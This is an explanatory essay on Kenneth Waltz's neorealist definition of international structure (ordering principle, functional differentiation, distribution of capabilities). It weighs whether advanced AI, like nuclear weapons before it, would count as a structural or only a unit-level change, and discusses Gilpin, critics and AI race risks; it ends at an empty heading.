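# Waltz's three-part definition of international structure and whether advanced AI could change it

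## What does Waltz mean by the structure of international politics?

Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) was an American political scientist who taught for many years at the University of California, Berkeley. With *Theory of International Politics*, a book of 1979, he founded neorealism, also known as structural realism. Neorealists explain much of what states do by the situation that all states share, and only secondarily by their rulers, cultures or creeds. In chapter 5 of the book Waltz sets out what he means by the structure of a political system. His definition has three parts:

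1. The **ordering principle**: whether the members of the system merely coordinate, with nobody in charge, or stand in relations of command and obedience.
2. **Functional differentiation**: whether the members perform different, specified tasks.
3. The **distribution of capabilities**: how much power each member has compared with the rest.

In Waltz's terms, today's states have no government above them, all do much the same job, and differ greatly in power.

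Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, argues that these three parts are neither an accurate nor a fruitful way to depict political systems, though he reports that scholars of international relations still largely take them for granted. The definition helps make vague predictions that AI will transform world politics more specific, because for AI to change the structure of international politics in Waltz's sense, at least one of the three parts would have to change.

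### What the definition leaves out

Waltz defines a system as interacting units and a structure. The units are the major political actors of an age, which have been city-states in some periods and empires in others, and are states today. The structure is how those units are arranged. Waltz argues that a definition of structure must leave out the units' characteristics, such as their leaders, ideologies and economic institutions, and their interactions, such as trade, diplomacy and war.

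Waltz's definition of structure leaves out almost everything that newspapers report about states, because he wants to separate causes that lie in the arrangement of states from causes that lie in the states themselves. Suppose that a democracy and a dictatorship both arm when a neighbour arms. Their regimes differ, so the regimes cannot explain why they act alike, and some pressure on both states must be part of the cause. If "structure" included the type of regime, every coup would change the structure, and nobody could ask whether a war came from the character of the states or from their arrangement.

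In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz calls structure a "set of constraining conditions". He thinks it affects behaviour indirectly, through socialization and competition. In socialization, the members of a group pick up its habits, and those who refuse suffer for it in some way. In competition, some members do well and the others copy them or fall behind. The survivors eventually resemble each other, even if none of them understands why their methods succeeded.

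The excluded matters are still important. In a later article, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz grants that "everything is related to everything else" and describes a theory as a device that isolates one realm so that people can deal with it intellectually. A theory built this way can explain why states under similar pressure tend to behave alike, but it is of little help in explaining why a particular government went to war in a particular week.

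Much of the difficulty in applying the definition comes from the word "relation", which can mean either how units interact or how they are positioned relative to one another. Waltz includes only their position in structure. Britain and the United States fought each other in 1812 and fought as allies in 1942, so their interaction had changed greatly. Their relative position also changed in that period because the United States overtook Britain in power, but it stayed the same in one respect, since neither country had authority over the other in either year. Waltz borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Meyer Fortes, in which structure is like grammar and syntax, while actual dealings between people are like speech, which can vary widely without any change in grammar.

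A structure can therefore outlast large changes in personalities and conduct. Fields with quite different subject matter can also have similar structures if their parts stand in similar positions, which later allows Waltz to compare states with firms.

### The three parts inside a state

Waltz introduces the three parts through domestic politics, where they are easier to see. Its units are offices and agencies, and its ordering principle is hierarchy, in which some units are entitled to command and others have to obey. For Waltz, the chain of command can be incomplete or ambiguous as long as the offices have different degrees of authority and people broadly agree on who may do what.

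That agreement introduces functional differentiation. In the United States, Congress raises the armed forces and the President commands them. Congress also makes the laws, which the executive enforces and judges interpret. Britain has a legislature and a chief executive too, but its constitution combines their tasks differently, since the Prime Minister normally leads the majority in Parliament.

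Waltz also includes the distribution of capabilities, meaning how strong the units are relative to one another at a given time, because even a full account of offices and tasks would leave this out. A President can gain or lose power relative to Congress while the constitutional duties of both do not change. The same is true of a Prime Minister and Parliament.

He then uses the two countries to argue that arrangement has effects of its own. Waltz argues that the British arrangement makes Prime Ministers cautious, even though a Prime Minister with a majority looks stronger on paper than a President whom Congress can defy. Prime Ministers usually reach the office after long service in the House of Commons, they keep it by holding their party together, and they hesitate to propose measures that would split it. A President does not depend on Congress to stay in office from month to month, and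 so can ask for a great deal in public and put up with defeats. Many different people have held both offices, so to the extent that the contrast persists, their personalities are a poor explanation for it. Waltz claims only that structure makes conduct similar, not uniform, and that it is one cause among several.

### How an order can arise that nobody designed

International politics has no government over the states, unlike domestic politics, which has constitutions, offices and officials. Waltz calls this condition anarchy. He recognizes that it is not obvious how states can have an arrangement, let alone one that constrains them, if nobody arranged them. He turns to the economist's account of a market for an answer.

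In a town with a hundred bakers, each baker wants to earn a living and none intends to create "the bread market". But their separate decisions about how much to bake and what to charge, together with their customers' decisions, produce a going price that no baker chose and every baker has to accept. A baker who charges much more loses customers, and one whose costs are higher than the others' loses money and eventually closes. The bakers who remain therefore have similar costs and methods. Competition has kept their profits low, though they may all have wanted high ones.

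Three features of this story matter to Waltz. First, the order is a by-product of units looking after themselves. Second, no single unit can control the order once it exists. Third, the results can differ from what every participant wanted, so an observer who knew only the bakers' intentions would predict the outcome badly. The market is a cause because it makes some courses of action costly and others rewarding, but Waltz is explicit that it is not an agent that does things to bakers.

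States, he argues, are in a similar position. Each pursued its own interests, and by coexisting they unintentionally created an international system that now limits the choices of all of them, including the strongest. Markets and international politics are both **self-help** systems, in which a unit's survival and prosperity depend on its own efforts because no higher authority will reliably step in to save it. A state may still seek allies, but it makes that decision itself and bears the risk that they will not come to its aid.

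Waltz himself says the analogy is limited, because firms compete under laws. Governments set food standards, break up monopolies and punish anyone who shoots a competitor. States have no government above them, so self-help among them goes much further.

The account also needs an assumption about what the units want. Waltz assumes that states seek to survive, much as economists assume that firms seek profit. He calls this a radical simplification and asks us to judge it by its usefulness instead of its literal truth. Beyond survival, states may want anything from conquering the world to being left in peace, but they must survive to pursue almost any of these aims. He allows for exceptions, since a state may value some other goal more highly and may even prefer to merge with a neighbour. The account relies on this assumption less than it might seem to, because competition can still operate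 when some states are imprudent, as long as those states tend to suffer for it and others notice.

### The three parts among states

For Waltz, the ordering principle of the international system is anarchy, which means that no state is entitled to command and none is bound to obey. Anarchy in this sense is not chaos, and it can coexist with long periods of peace and many treaties. Waltz holds that anarchy and hierarchy are the only two ordering principles.

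On functional differentiation, Waltz calls states "like units" because they face similar tasks. Iceland and China differ in most respects, but each has to make and enforce laws, raise revenue, provide for its people and see to its own defence, and each decides for itself how to do so. Iceland keeps no standing army and relies on allies, but defence is still its task and relying on allies is its own decision. Within a government, the treasury, the courts and the army do different jobs. States have no comparable division of labour, so Waltz distinguishes them by how well they can perform similar tasks.

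Waltz links this likeness to anarchy. A unit that specialises must rely on others for what it no longer provides for itself, which is dangerous under anarchy because nobody guarantees the supply. He concludes that states will remain like units as long as anarchy lasts, so a description of international structure can leave out functional differentiation. Only the ordering principle and the distribution of capabilities can vary.

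Waltz excludes the attributes of states from his definition of structure but includes the distribution of capabilities. He argues that although a state's strength is an attribute of that state, the distribution of strength across states is not an attribute of any one of them. Similarly, an airline's accounts show its own turnover, but not that two airlines carry nearly all the passengers on a route, which is a fact about the market. Information about the United States alone would not reveal that the world of 1960 had two great powers. The number of great powers is the system's polarity. A system is unipolar with one great power, bipolar with two, and multipolar with three or more.

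The reply works, but it allows only one attribute, and a critic may well ask why the definition should include power and not ideology, since one could also describe the spread of democracy across states as a system-wide distribution. Waltz's reasons are partly practical. He thinks relative power is the best indicator of where a unit stands in a self-help system, and he wants a definition that explains a lot with few elements.

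Waltz excludes alliances from structure for a different reason. Although they seem to describe how states are placed, they are dealings among the units. Economists call an industry with a handful of sellers an oligopoly whether or not the sellers are on good terms, and Waltz counts great powers the same way. A bipolar world is therefore still bipolar if its two great powers become friends.

### A looser sense of "structure"

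Writers on AI often use "structure" more broadly than Waltz does. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) object to sorting all of AI's dangers into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it for bad ends. Both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. Technology can also do harm by changing the environment and incentives that people face, which is what they mean by structure. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent but contested reading, its interlocking timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause and widen the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

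An example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe on nuclear strategy shows how far their idea of structure is from Waltz's. Deterrence rests on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI might weaken that confidence by making it easier to track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. In a crisis, a government that feared for its arsenal might escalate first, even if its aims were purely defensive. They consider this a structural effect because the danger would rise without any accident or ill will.

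On Waltz's definition, the structure could be unchanged. There would still be no government over the states, the states would have the same tasks, and the same number of great powers might face each other, though more nervously. If one state gained the ability to disarm all the others, the distribution of capabilities could shift too, but greater fear in a crisis does not imply that any state has gained that ability. Waltz offered his definition to replace words such as "environment", "situation" and "context", which he found too vague to build a theory on.

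This difference reflects purpose more than disagreement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want to find points at which policy could reduce risk, and a broad notion of structure suits that aim. The two senses also overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain that AI is harder to regulate between countries than within one because there is no overarching legitimate authority between countries, which is what Waltz calls anarchy. They also give an example of self-help when they quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected his country to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post on which Jess Whittlestone collaborated, adopts their usage and draws most of its points from their work. A claim that AI poses "structural risks" is therefore not enough to show that AI would change the structure of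 international politics as Waltz understood it.

### Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

The AI developments that could most plausibly matter for Waltz's structure are more extreme than nervous deterrence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom provides two terms for them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough for its holder to achieve complete domination of the world. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that such a lead depends on its setting, since a weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating the world may also require much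 more power than destroying it. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so it leaves open whether anyone would end up ruling.

An argument that Bostrom traces to the mathematician I. J. Good connects the two ideas. In 1965 Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. He called this an "intelligence explosion". If one happened, whoever was slightly ahead at the start might soon be very far ahead. How far a real lead would grow depends on how fast the process ran and how quickly rivals could copy it, and Good's argument doesn't establish either.

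By late 2026 the leading companies were making large claims, though smaller ones than this. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, which is a lower bar than far surpassing them. Within ten days in November, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Alibaba all released newer flagship models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) collects the makers' own test results, which are not independent measurements. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, and 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, using tools. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic's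 own table shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead by 53.9% to 51.4%. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that weekly requests to the company's frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold.

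## When does the structure change, on Waltz's definition?

Near the end of chapter 5 of *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz turns his three-part definition into criteria for deciding whether a system has changed. Applying them means asking three questions in order:

1. **Has one ordering principle replaced the other?** If states that answered to nobody came under a government entitled to command them, hierarchy would have replaced anarchy. Waltz says that this transforms the system.
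2. **Do the units now have different functions?** France's constitution of 1958 shifted powers from parliament to the President and the government, which would be a structural change inside a hierarchy. Waltz drops this question for anarchic systems, because their units all do much the same job, though some critics dispute that.
3. **Has the distribution of capabilities changed?** This question applies under anarchy and hierarchy alike.

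If the answer to every question is "no", the change is at the unit level, however much it matters to the people living through it. If a government over states ever appeared, the question of whether states perform different functions would also apply.

### Alliances and party systems

Alliances are the hardest thing to leave out of the count, and Waltz uses political parties to explain why he excludes them. Suppose a country has eight parties. The party system changes if mergers and failures reduce them to two, but not if the eight form two blocs to fight an election, because all eight still exist and each can leave its bloc after the vote. By the same reasoning, a world with three or more great powers is still multipolar when they have split into two alliances.

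An ally's defection mattered less in the Cold War than it would have before 1914, although the great powers of Europe had also formed two camps then. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz points out that the main members of the earlier alliances were of similar size, so the defection of one would have left its partners exposed. In the Cold War, the United States or the Soviet Union provided most of the security for its bloc. France withdrew from NATO's command structure and China broke with Moscow, but in Waltz's view neither departure shifted the central balance even slightly. American officials had warned for years about the combined strength of the Soviet Union and China, yet after the split they did not announce that the defence budget could fall by a fifth or a tenth.

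Waltz probably understates the importance of the Chinese case, since Washington used the Sino-Soviet split to its diplomatic advantage in the 1970s. Still, there were two camps in both periods, so counting camps cannot explain why a defection was much more dangerous in one than in the other.

### Democracy, trade and institutions

In the 1990s many scholars thought that democracy, economic interdependence and international institutions were transforming international politics. Waltz denies it in all three cases.

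Waltz grants that democracies rarely fight each other, but he argues that a world made up entirely of democracies would still have no authority above the states, so none of them could be sure that today's friend would not be tomorrow's enemy. He also doubts that shared democracy explains every peace between democracies. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in Sudan. Waltz agrees with the political scientist Christopher Layne that fear of a third party, which at Fashoda was Germany, did more to avert such wars than any reluctance to fight a fellow democracy.

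Waltz's definition alone implies that universal democracy would not be a structural change. Whether it would end war is an empirical question, and Waltz writes that structural realist theory is wrong if the democratic peace thesis is right. Because the definition can't settle that question, one can accept his classification and still believe that the spread of democracy has done more for peace than any change in the number of great powers.

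Waltz makes a similar argument about trade. Germany and Britain were each other's second-best customers before they fought the First World War. Soviet planners made distant factories depend on one another's products, but the country still broke up. Waltz suspects that close economic ties are more a result of peace than a cause of it. He accepts that full integration would turn international politics into national politics, but the structural change would then be the creation of a common government, even if trade did much to bring it about.

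NATO is an awkward example for Waltz. He expected the alliance to dwindle after the Cold War and eventually disappear, but it took in new members. He argues that it survived because the United States wanted it to, as a way to keep a grip on European foreign and military policy, and he attributes his failed forecast to underestimating "America's folly". This explanation is a bit too easy, because a theorist who can blame a missed prediction on folly risks very little by predicting. But his classification of NATO does not depend on it. The alliance had 2,640 officials at its headquarters in 1993, but it was still a treaty among states, and those states decided its future. An institution would change the ordering principle only if it had the authority to command its members, including the strong ones.

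### How large a shift in power counts?

Waltz is less clear about the distribution of capabilities. On page 101 of *Theory of International Politics* he writes that changes in this distribution are changes of system. Taken literally, this means the system changes whenever one country's economy outgrows another's. Yet on page 97 he writes that students of international politics distinguish systems only by the number of their great powers. Later in the book he goes further, saying that the structure of international politics has changed only once in modern history, by which he means the shift of 1945. Great powers had come and gone for three centuries before that, with Sweden and Spain dropping out and Russia and Prussia joining.

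This allows three thresholds for structural change: any shift in relative power, any change in the number of great powers, or only a move between multipolarity, bipolarity and unipolarity. The First World War, for example, destroyed Austria-Hungary but left several great powers, so the number changed while the system stayed multipolar. Different thresholds may explain why published counts of structural change differ. Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, counts four shifts of polarity since 1900: one after each world war, one after the Cold War, and one that he thinks is now under way. He also quotes Randall Schweller, who wrote in 2003 that polarity had changed only twice.

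The literal reading of page 101 is hard to defend, because it would make structure change constantly, and Waltz wants structure to explain what persists. His 2000 article favours the stricter of the other two readings, since he writes there that significant changes come when the number of great powers falls to two or one. He reasons that with three or more great powers, each relies partly on allies for security and has to estimate how strong a coalition is and whether it will hold together, whereas with two, each mainly has to watch the other. A fall from six great powers to five leaves most of that guesswork in place, so it is a borderline case of structural change at best.

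In the 2000 article, Waltz also introduces a distinction between changes *of* the system, which would make old ways of thinking about it irrelevant, and changes *in* the system, which happen all the time at the unit level. He counts better transport, better communications and nuclear weapons as changes in the system. Changes of polarity do not fit neatly under either heading, because he says they are structural, and therefore distinct from unit-level changes, but have never transformed the system. In 1979 he had called them changes of system.

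Waltz concludes that the disappearance of the Soviet Union "remade" the structure without transforming international politics, and that a transformation would require states no longer having to help themselves. He therefore recognises two sizes of structural change. Here, "transformation" means the replacement of one ordering principle by the other, and "change of polarity" means a change in the number of great powers that leaves anarchy in place. Other writers use the words differently. Toft, for example, calls a shift of polarity a "systemic transformation", a description Waltz refused to give the events of 1991.

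### The cases of 1945 and 1991

Historians usually count seven great powers on the eve of the Second World War: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. By the end of the war, Germany, Italy and Japan had lost, and Britain and France could no longer keep pace with the Soviet Union and the United States. States founded the United Nations in 1945, but its Charter allows any of the five permanent members of the Security Council to veto enforcement, so it could not command the strongest states and anarchy continued. The number of great powers had fallen to two, which on Waltz's test is a change of polarity.

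The new distribution affected how the two remaining great powers behaved. In Waltz's view, the United States was responding to its changed position when it broke with a long tradition of acting alone and avoiding lasting commitments. Other effects of bipolarity are hard to isolate because the atomic bomb arrived in the same year. Waltz thinks nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, so the absence of war between the superpowers has at least two possible explanations.

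In 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. The number of great powers fell from two to one, and no government appeared above the states. This was another change of polarity, from bipolar to unipolar.

Waltz says that the people who started the Soviet Union's reforms were old party officials trying to repair the economy and preserve the country's position in the world. Economic reform is a unit-level change, but in this case it helped bring about a structural change that the reformers did not want. One therefore has to apply the test to the result of a process as well as to the event that starts it. The same is true of a new technology, which is not structural in itself but could change the number of great powers as it spreads.

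Waltz also claims that the Cold War ended only when the bipolar structure disappeared, as his theory had led him to expect. The dates don't fit this neatly, because the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 but the Soviet Union survived until December 1991. Waltz could answer that Soviet power was already visibly declining by the late 1980s, which he mentions elsewhere in the article. But if bipolarity was fading before the Soviet state dissolved, the date of its end is a matter of judgement, and it is difficult to check whether the Cold War lasted exactly as long as bipolarity. Scholars also disagree about the present structure, mainly over how to rank great powers. Toft argues that American unipolarity gave way to bipolarity with China in the late 2010s, while others see a multipolar world that includes Russia, or think that unipolarity persists.

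### Gilpin's three kinds of change

Robert Gilpin, another American realist, published a rival classification in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), two years after Waltz's book. He shares Waltz's view that the fundamental nature of international relations has not changed over the millennia, but he is more interested in who runs the system in a given period. He distinguishes three kinds of change. In **systems change**, the main type of actor changes, as when nation-states replaced the political forms of medieval Europe. In **systemic change**, the governance of the system changes, typically because a rising state replaces a declining one as the dominant power. By governance he means the distribution of power, the rules, and the hierarchy of prestige, or reputation for power. In **interaction change**, states alter their regular dealings with one another.

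The two schemes classify some of the same events quite differently:

| Event | Waltz's test | Gilpin's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| States form a new alliance | Unit-level change | Interaction change |
| A rising state overtakes the dominant one, and the number of great powers stays the same | No change of polarity | Systemic change |
| The Soviet collapse leaves one great power | Change of polarity | Systemic change |
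| Nation-states replace city-states, with no government above them | Anarchy remains; polarity may or may not change | Systems change |

Gilpin wrote before the Soviet collapse. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) classifies the collapse as a "systemic transition", using a scheme that draws on Gilpin's. Gilpin regards systemic change as a change within the system, which is closer to Waltz's 2000 wording than to his 1979 wording.

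Gilpin and Waltz differ most visibly when one great power overtakes another. If there are two great powers and the weaker becomes the stronger, Gilpin would see a change in who governs the world, with new rules likely to follow. Waltz would see no change in structure, because there would still be two great powers. His definition leaves out a shift that both governments would care about enormously, which is a real drawback of defining structure so sparely.

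The schemes also differ on empire. Gilpin treats control as a matter of degree. He lists domination by a single state as one of three historical forms of control, alongside bipolarity and the balance of power, and thinks it was the most common until modern times. Waltz's definition requires a distinction that Gilpin's does not, between a dominant state that others still have the right to refuse and a ruler they are bound to obey.

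Some disagreements disappear once people say which system they mean. Gilpin describes the unification of Germany in 1871 as an interaction change in European politics, a systemic change in central Europe and a systems change among the German states. The answer under Waltz's test also depends on the system. Among the German states, a common government replaced anarchy, which counts as a transformation. In Europe as a whole, Prussia had already been a great power and the new Germany took its place, so the number of great powers did not change, even though one of them had become much stronger. Gilpin concedes that any such typology is largely arbitrary and depends on the theory behind it. That seems right, so the choice of typology should depend on the question being asked. Waltz's test suits the question of whether states still have to look after themselves.

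Waltz's definition is much less suited to detecting a change in the type of actor. He and colleagues suggest that AI may shift power towards corporations, non-governmental organisations and wealthy individuals, and they class this as a possible "systems transition", the deepest of their three kinds. By Waltz's criteria, a world in which companies had displaced states as the main actors would still be anarchic if no one had authority over them. He and colleagues are unsure that the transition will come, since the United States and China still practise great-power politics between states.

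## Why did nuclear weapons not count as a change of structure, and is AI different?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest technological case for Waltz's test because they allow a government to destroy another country within hours without first defeating its army. In his 2000 article, Waltz calls their introduction the greatest unit-level change in modern history, and perhaps in all of history, but he denies that they changed the structure of international politics. If he is right, a technology can transform warfare without changing the arrangement of states, and AI might do the same.

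### Why Waltz counts the bomb as a unit-level change

Waltz argues that nuclear weapons changed how some states protect themselves, and possibly how they protect others, but that states still have to look after themselves. For example, Charles de Gaulle doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, so France built its own arsenal and first tested a bomb in 1960. France was relying on itself, as states with no government above them ordinarily do. The number of great powers did not depend on how many states had the bomb either. Waltz counted two from 1945, four years before the Soviet Union tested one, and he still counted two after Britain, France and China had tested theirs.

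Two decades before he published the three-part definition, Waltz had already speculated that nuclear weapons might prevent some wars but could not change the anarchic system, according to E-International Relations' account of *Man, the State, and War* (1959). He thought only a world state with complete control over the use of violence could do that, and he did not think one was possible.

In his 1988 article, Waltz explains how a unit-level change can still have very large effects. With conventional weapons, he reasons, a government can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win, since it may expect to survive a defeat. Against a nuclear-armed state, it would have to be certain of success, because a few surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. The mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, so the defender does not have to convince anyone that it would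 retaliate. It does need a **second-strike capability**, meaning forces that can survive an attack and hit back.

Waltz concludes that the probability of major war among nuclear-armed states "approaches zero". Great powers used to fight more wars than minor states, which he links to their standing in the system, but nuclear weapons have increasingly left war to poor and weak states. He writes that this unit-level change "has dramatically reduced a structural effect".

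That forecast may be too confident, since bipolarity could explain part of the long peace. India and Pakistan also fought around Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, although that war stayed limited. But the judgment that nuclear weapons did not change the structure does not depend on the forecast, because no authority over the states appeared, whether or not the weapons prevented a third world war.

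The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* draws out a more awkward implication of Waltz's view. If every nuclear power can deter every other, the weak are as strong as the strong, and it is unclear why the distribution of capabilities should matter much. The best answer is probably that nuclear weapons make states equal only in their ability to deter an attack on what they value most. North Korea may be able to deter an invasion, but it cannot protect distant allies or shape world trade. Counting great powers is therefore still informative, though it is a poorer guide than it once was to who could conquer whom.

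### Technology as a cause of structural change

None of the three parts of Waltz's definition mentions technology, so no invention can be part of the structure, but an invention can still cause the structure to change. Japan's government imported Western industry and weapons after 1868, and by the time Japan defeated Russia in 1905, it was becoming a great power. The addition of another great power changed the distribution of capabilities, though this was a borderline change of structure because the system was already multipolar.

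Possessing a technology does not by itself make a state a great power. Waltz ranks states by their combined capabilities, which include population, resources and economic strength as well as arms. Pakistan, for example, has nuclear weapons but is not a great power.

Waltz (1990) adds in *Realist Thought and Neorealist Theory* that new industrial and military technologies may change the character of a system without changing the theory that explains it. He quotes the economist Frank Knight, who wrote that economic theory applies to people with any wants, any resources and "any system of technology whatever". Electric light ruined many candle makers, but the same theory of supply and demand explains the markets for both candles and light bulbs.

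On this view, AI itself is not a structural change, however powerful it becomes, but one can coherently claim that it will cause one.

### What the critics say the definition misses

Several critics think Waltz gives up too much by keeping technology out of his definition of structure. Ruggie (1983), in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, an early review of Waltz's book, borrows the term **dynamic density** from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who used it for the quantity, speed and variety of transactions within a society. Durkheim thought that growth in dynamic density could transform a society. Ruggie sees an example in the shift from medieval to modern Europe, when larger populations and wider markets helped to remake property rights and political authority.

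Waltz places such transactions at the unit level. In his model, the structure shapes them but they do not reshape the structure. Ruggie objects that structural change ultimately comes only from unit-level processes. A theory that excludes these processes can be used to identify a structural change after it happens, but it provides no basis for predicting one. Waltz's theory therefore explains how anarchy persists but not how it might end.

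In reply, Waltz compares his work with the beginnings of economics. Seventeenth-century writers collected many facts about interest rates, bullion and prosperity, but they could not explain how an economy worked until the Physiocrats, a group of French thinkers, treated it as separate from the rest of society. This artificial separation made theory possible. Waltz writes that "theory, after all, is mostly omissions". He regards dynamic density as a force that develops within a society, not as part of any theory about that society. He agrees that such a force may first disrupt a society and then transform it.

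That answers the complaint that the definition is incomplete, but Ruggie's main point still holds. Waltz's theory specifies what would count as a change of structure but gives little help in forecasting one. Anyone asking whether AI will end anarchy has to look elsewhere for the causes. Ruggie did not claim that Waltz was wrong to expect continuity. In an earlier paper, he had tentatively concluded that denser global transactions had so far adapted the existing order of states without breaking it.

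Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little raise a different problem in *The Logic of Anarchy* (1993). They use **interaction capacity** to mean the transport, communications and shared organisation that determine how much units can deal with one another. The Roman Empire and Han China were both powerful, but neither could send an army against the other, so their relative strength hardly affected what either did. Socialization and competition also depend on contact between units. Interaction capacity is a condition of the whole system, so it is odd to place it at the unit level.

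Waltz had already answered a related doubt that Buzan expressed in an unpublished 1988 paper. He called the paper the most sensitive and insightful essay on neorealism he had read, but replied that listing a theory's omissions is not a valid criticism of it, because a critic who wants to add something has to rework the whole theory into a different one. That is a fair reply to a list of omissions, but it does not refute *The Logic of Anarchy*, which did rework the theory.

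The objection matters less for AI than for ancient empires. A missile can already travel between the United States and China in about half an hour, and a message arrives almost at once. AI can make their dealings faster and more complicated, but it will not connect states that had no contact before.

Glenn Snyder's *Process Variables in Neorealist Theory* (1996) proposes an amendment more sympathetic to Waltz's theory. Snyder defines **structural modifiers** as system-wide influences, such as military technology and shared norms, that alter the effects of anarchy and polarity without being part of either. The term describes nuclear weapons well, and Waltz's sentence about reducing a structural effect comes close to the same idea, so much of the disagreement is about what to call it.

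The label "unit-level" has a weakness, though. Whether a Russian submarine would survive an attack depends partly on what American sensors can find, so Russia's second-strike capability does not depend on Russia alone. The contest between hiding weapons and finding them seems to be a fact about the system, just as the distribution of capabilities is. Waltz could still leave it out of the structure, since he holds that the definition should contain what the theory requires, not everything that logic permits. But that does not justify treating a relation between two arsenals as an attribute of one state.

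Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) is harder for Waltz to answer. It stresses how geography and technology determine how much harm people can do to one another and how quickly. States can be reasonably safe without a common government where distance and slow armies limit violence. Deudney thinks they are no longer safe without one when they can destroy each other in an hour, as nuclear weapons allow, whereas Waltz thinks these weapons make anarchy safer. Deudney's remedy is a system of mutual restraints, including far-reaching arms control, rather than a world empire.

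Deudney's objection is a causal claim that the effects of anarchy depend on the available means of destruction. Waltz's defence of omissions does not answer it, because that defence addresses only whether the description is complete. Waltz insists that "the logic of anarchy does not vary with its content", yet in his own account of deterrence the results of anarchy vary a great deal. The two positions are compatible if "logic" means only that states have to help themselves, but we can infer little from that about whether they will fight. Deudney's objection therefore damages the theory's predictions more than its definition of structure, because an anarchy can be intolerably dangerous and still be an anarchy. States have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without creating a government over themselves.

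### How AI could make war likelier and leave the structure alone

Unit-level changes could make major war more common as well as rarer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways in which competition over AI might make it more likely, and most of them require neither a new great power nor a world government.

Automated warfare would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and governments might come to delegate even the launch of nuclear weapons to machines. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain from this, despite assurances from several, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They think automation could appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe similarly warns of a "flash war" that escalates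 faster than people can manage.

This directly challenges Waltz's optimism. Waltz argues that leaders stop running risks once they have to ask whether they would lose one city or two, which assumes that they have time to ask. AI could also support his optimism, since it might give leaders better information and be less prone to the emotions that distort human judgement. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this but add that AI short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively, and that adversaries may be able to manipulate it.

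Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that AI could threaten second-strike forces by making submarines and missiles easier to track. Some other analysts fear that it could make a leak-proof missile defence possible. On Waltz's reasoning, an attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, so modest improvements in tracking should not tempt a sensible government to strike. This is less reassuring for the defender because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire.

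**AI could strengthen cyber offence.** A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Each side could then expect to win, which is a known cause of war. Attackers could also use AI against nuclear command systems, although defenders would have AI too.

Waltz calls conventional weapons relative because a country has to keep comparing its forces with its neighbour's. He calls nuclear weapons absolute because a country with a secure second-strike capability can stop building, since more warheads would not make it safer. AI seems closer to the conventional case, so the pressure to race may persist. Much of its military value may lie in being ahead, and nobody has identified a level that would be enough. AI capabilities are also harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may easily misjudge who is leading.

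Talk of an AI race is already common in Washington. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire artificial general intelligence. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States might help create the race it fears. Dafoe adds that a high-stakes race can push competitors to cut corners on safety.

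Anarchy makes such races possible but does not fully explain them. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads long after both had second-strike forces. Waltz calls this a puzzle whose explanation lies inside the two countries. Some of the enthusiasm for an AI race may also have domestic causes.

In the extreme case, a state might attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless activity. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think a government might take such a risk again, especially if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A large share of the world's advanced chips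 comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could also worsen the dispute over the island, which already threatens to bring China and the United States to war.

Throughout all this, China and the United States would still answer to no common authority, and both would still be great powers. A war between them could change the structure by ruining one of them, but the danger beforehand would be a unit-level development, as Waltz says of nuclear weapons. Anyone who accepts that nuclear weapons could help keep the peace without changing the structure should accept that AI could also help destroy the peace without a structural change.

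### Two claimed differences from nuclear weapons

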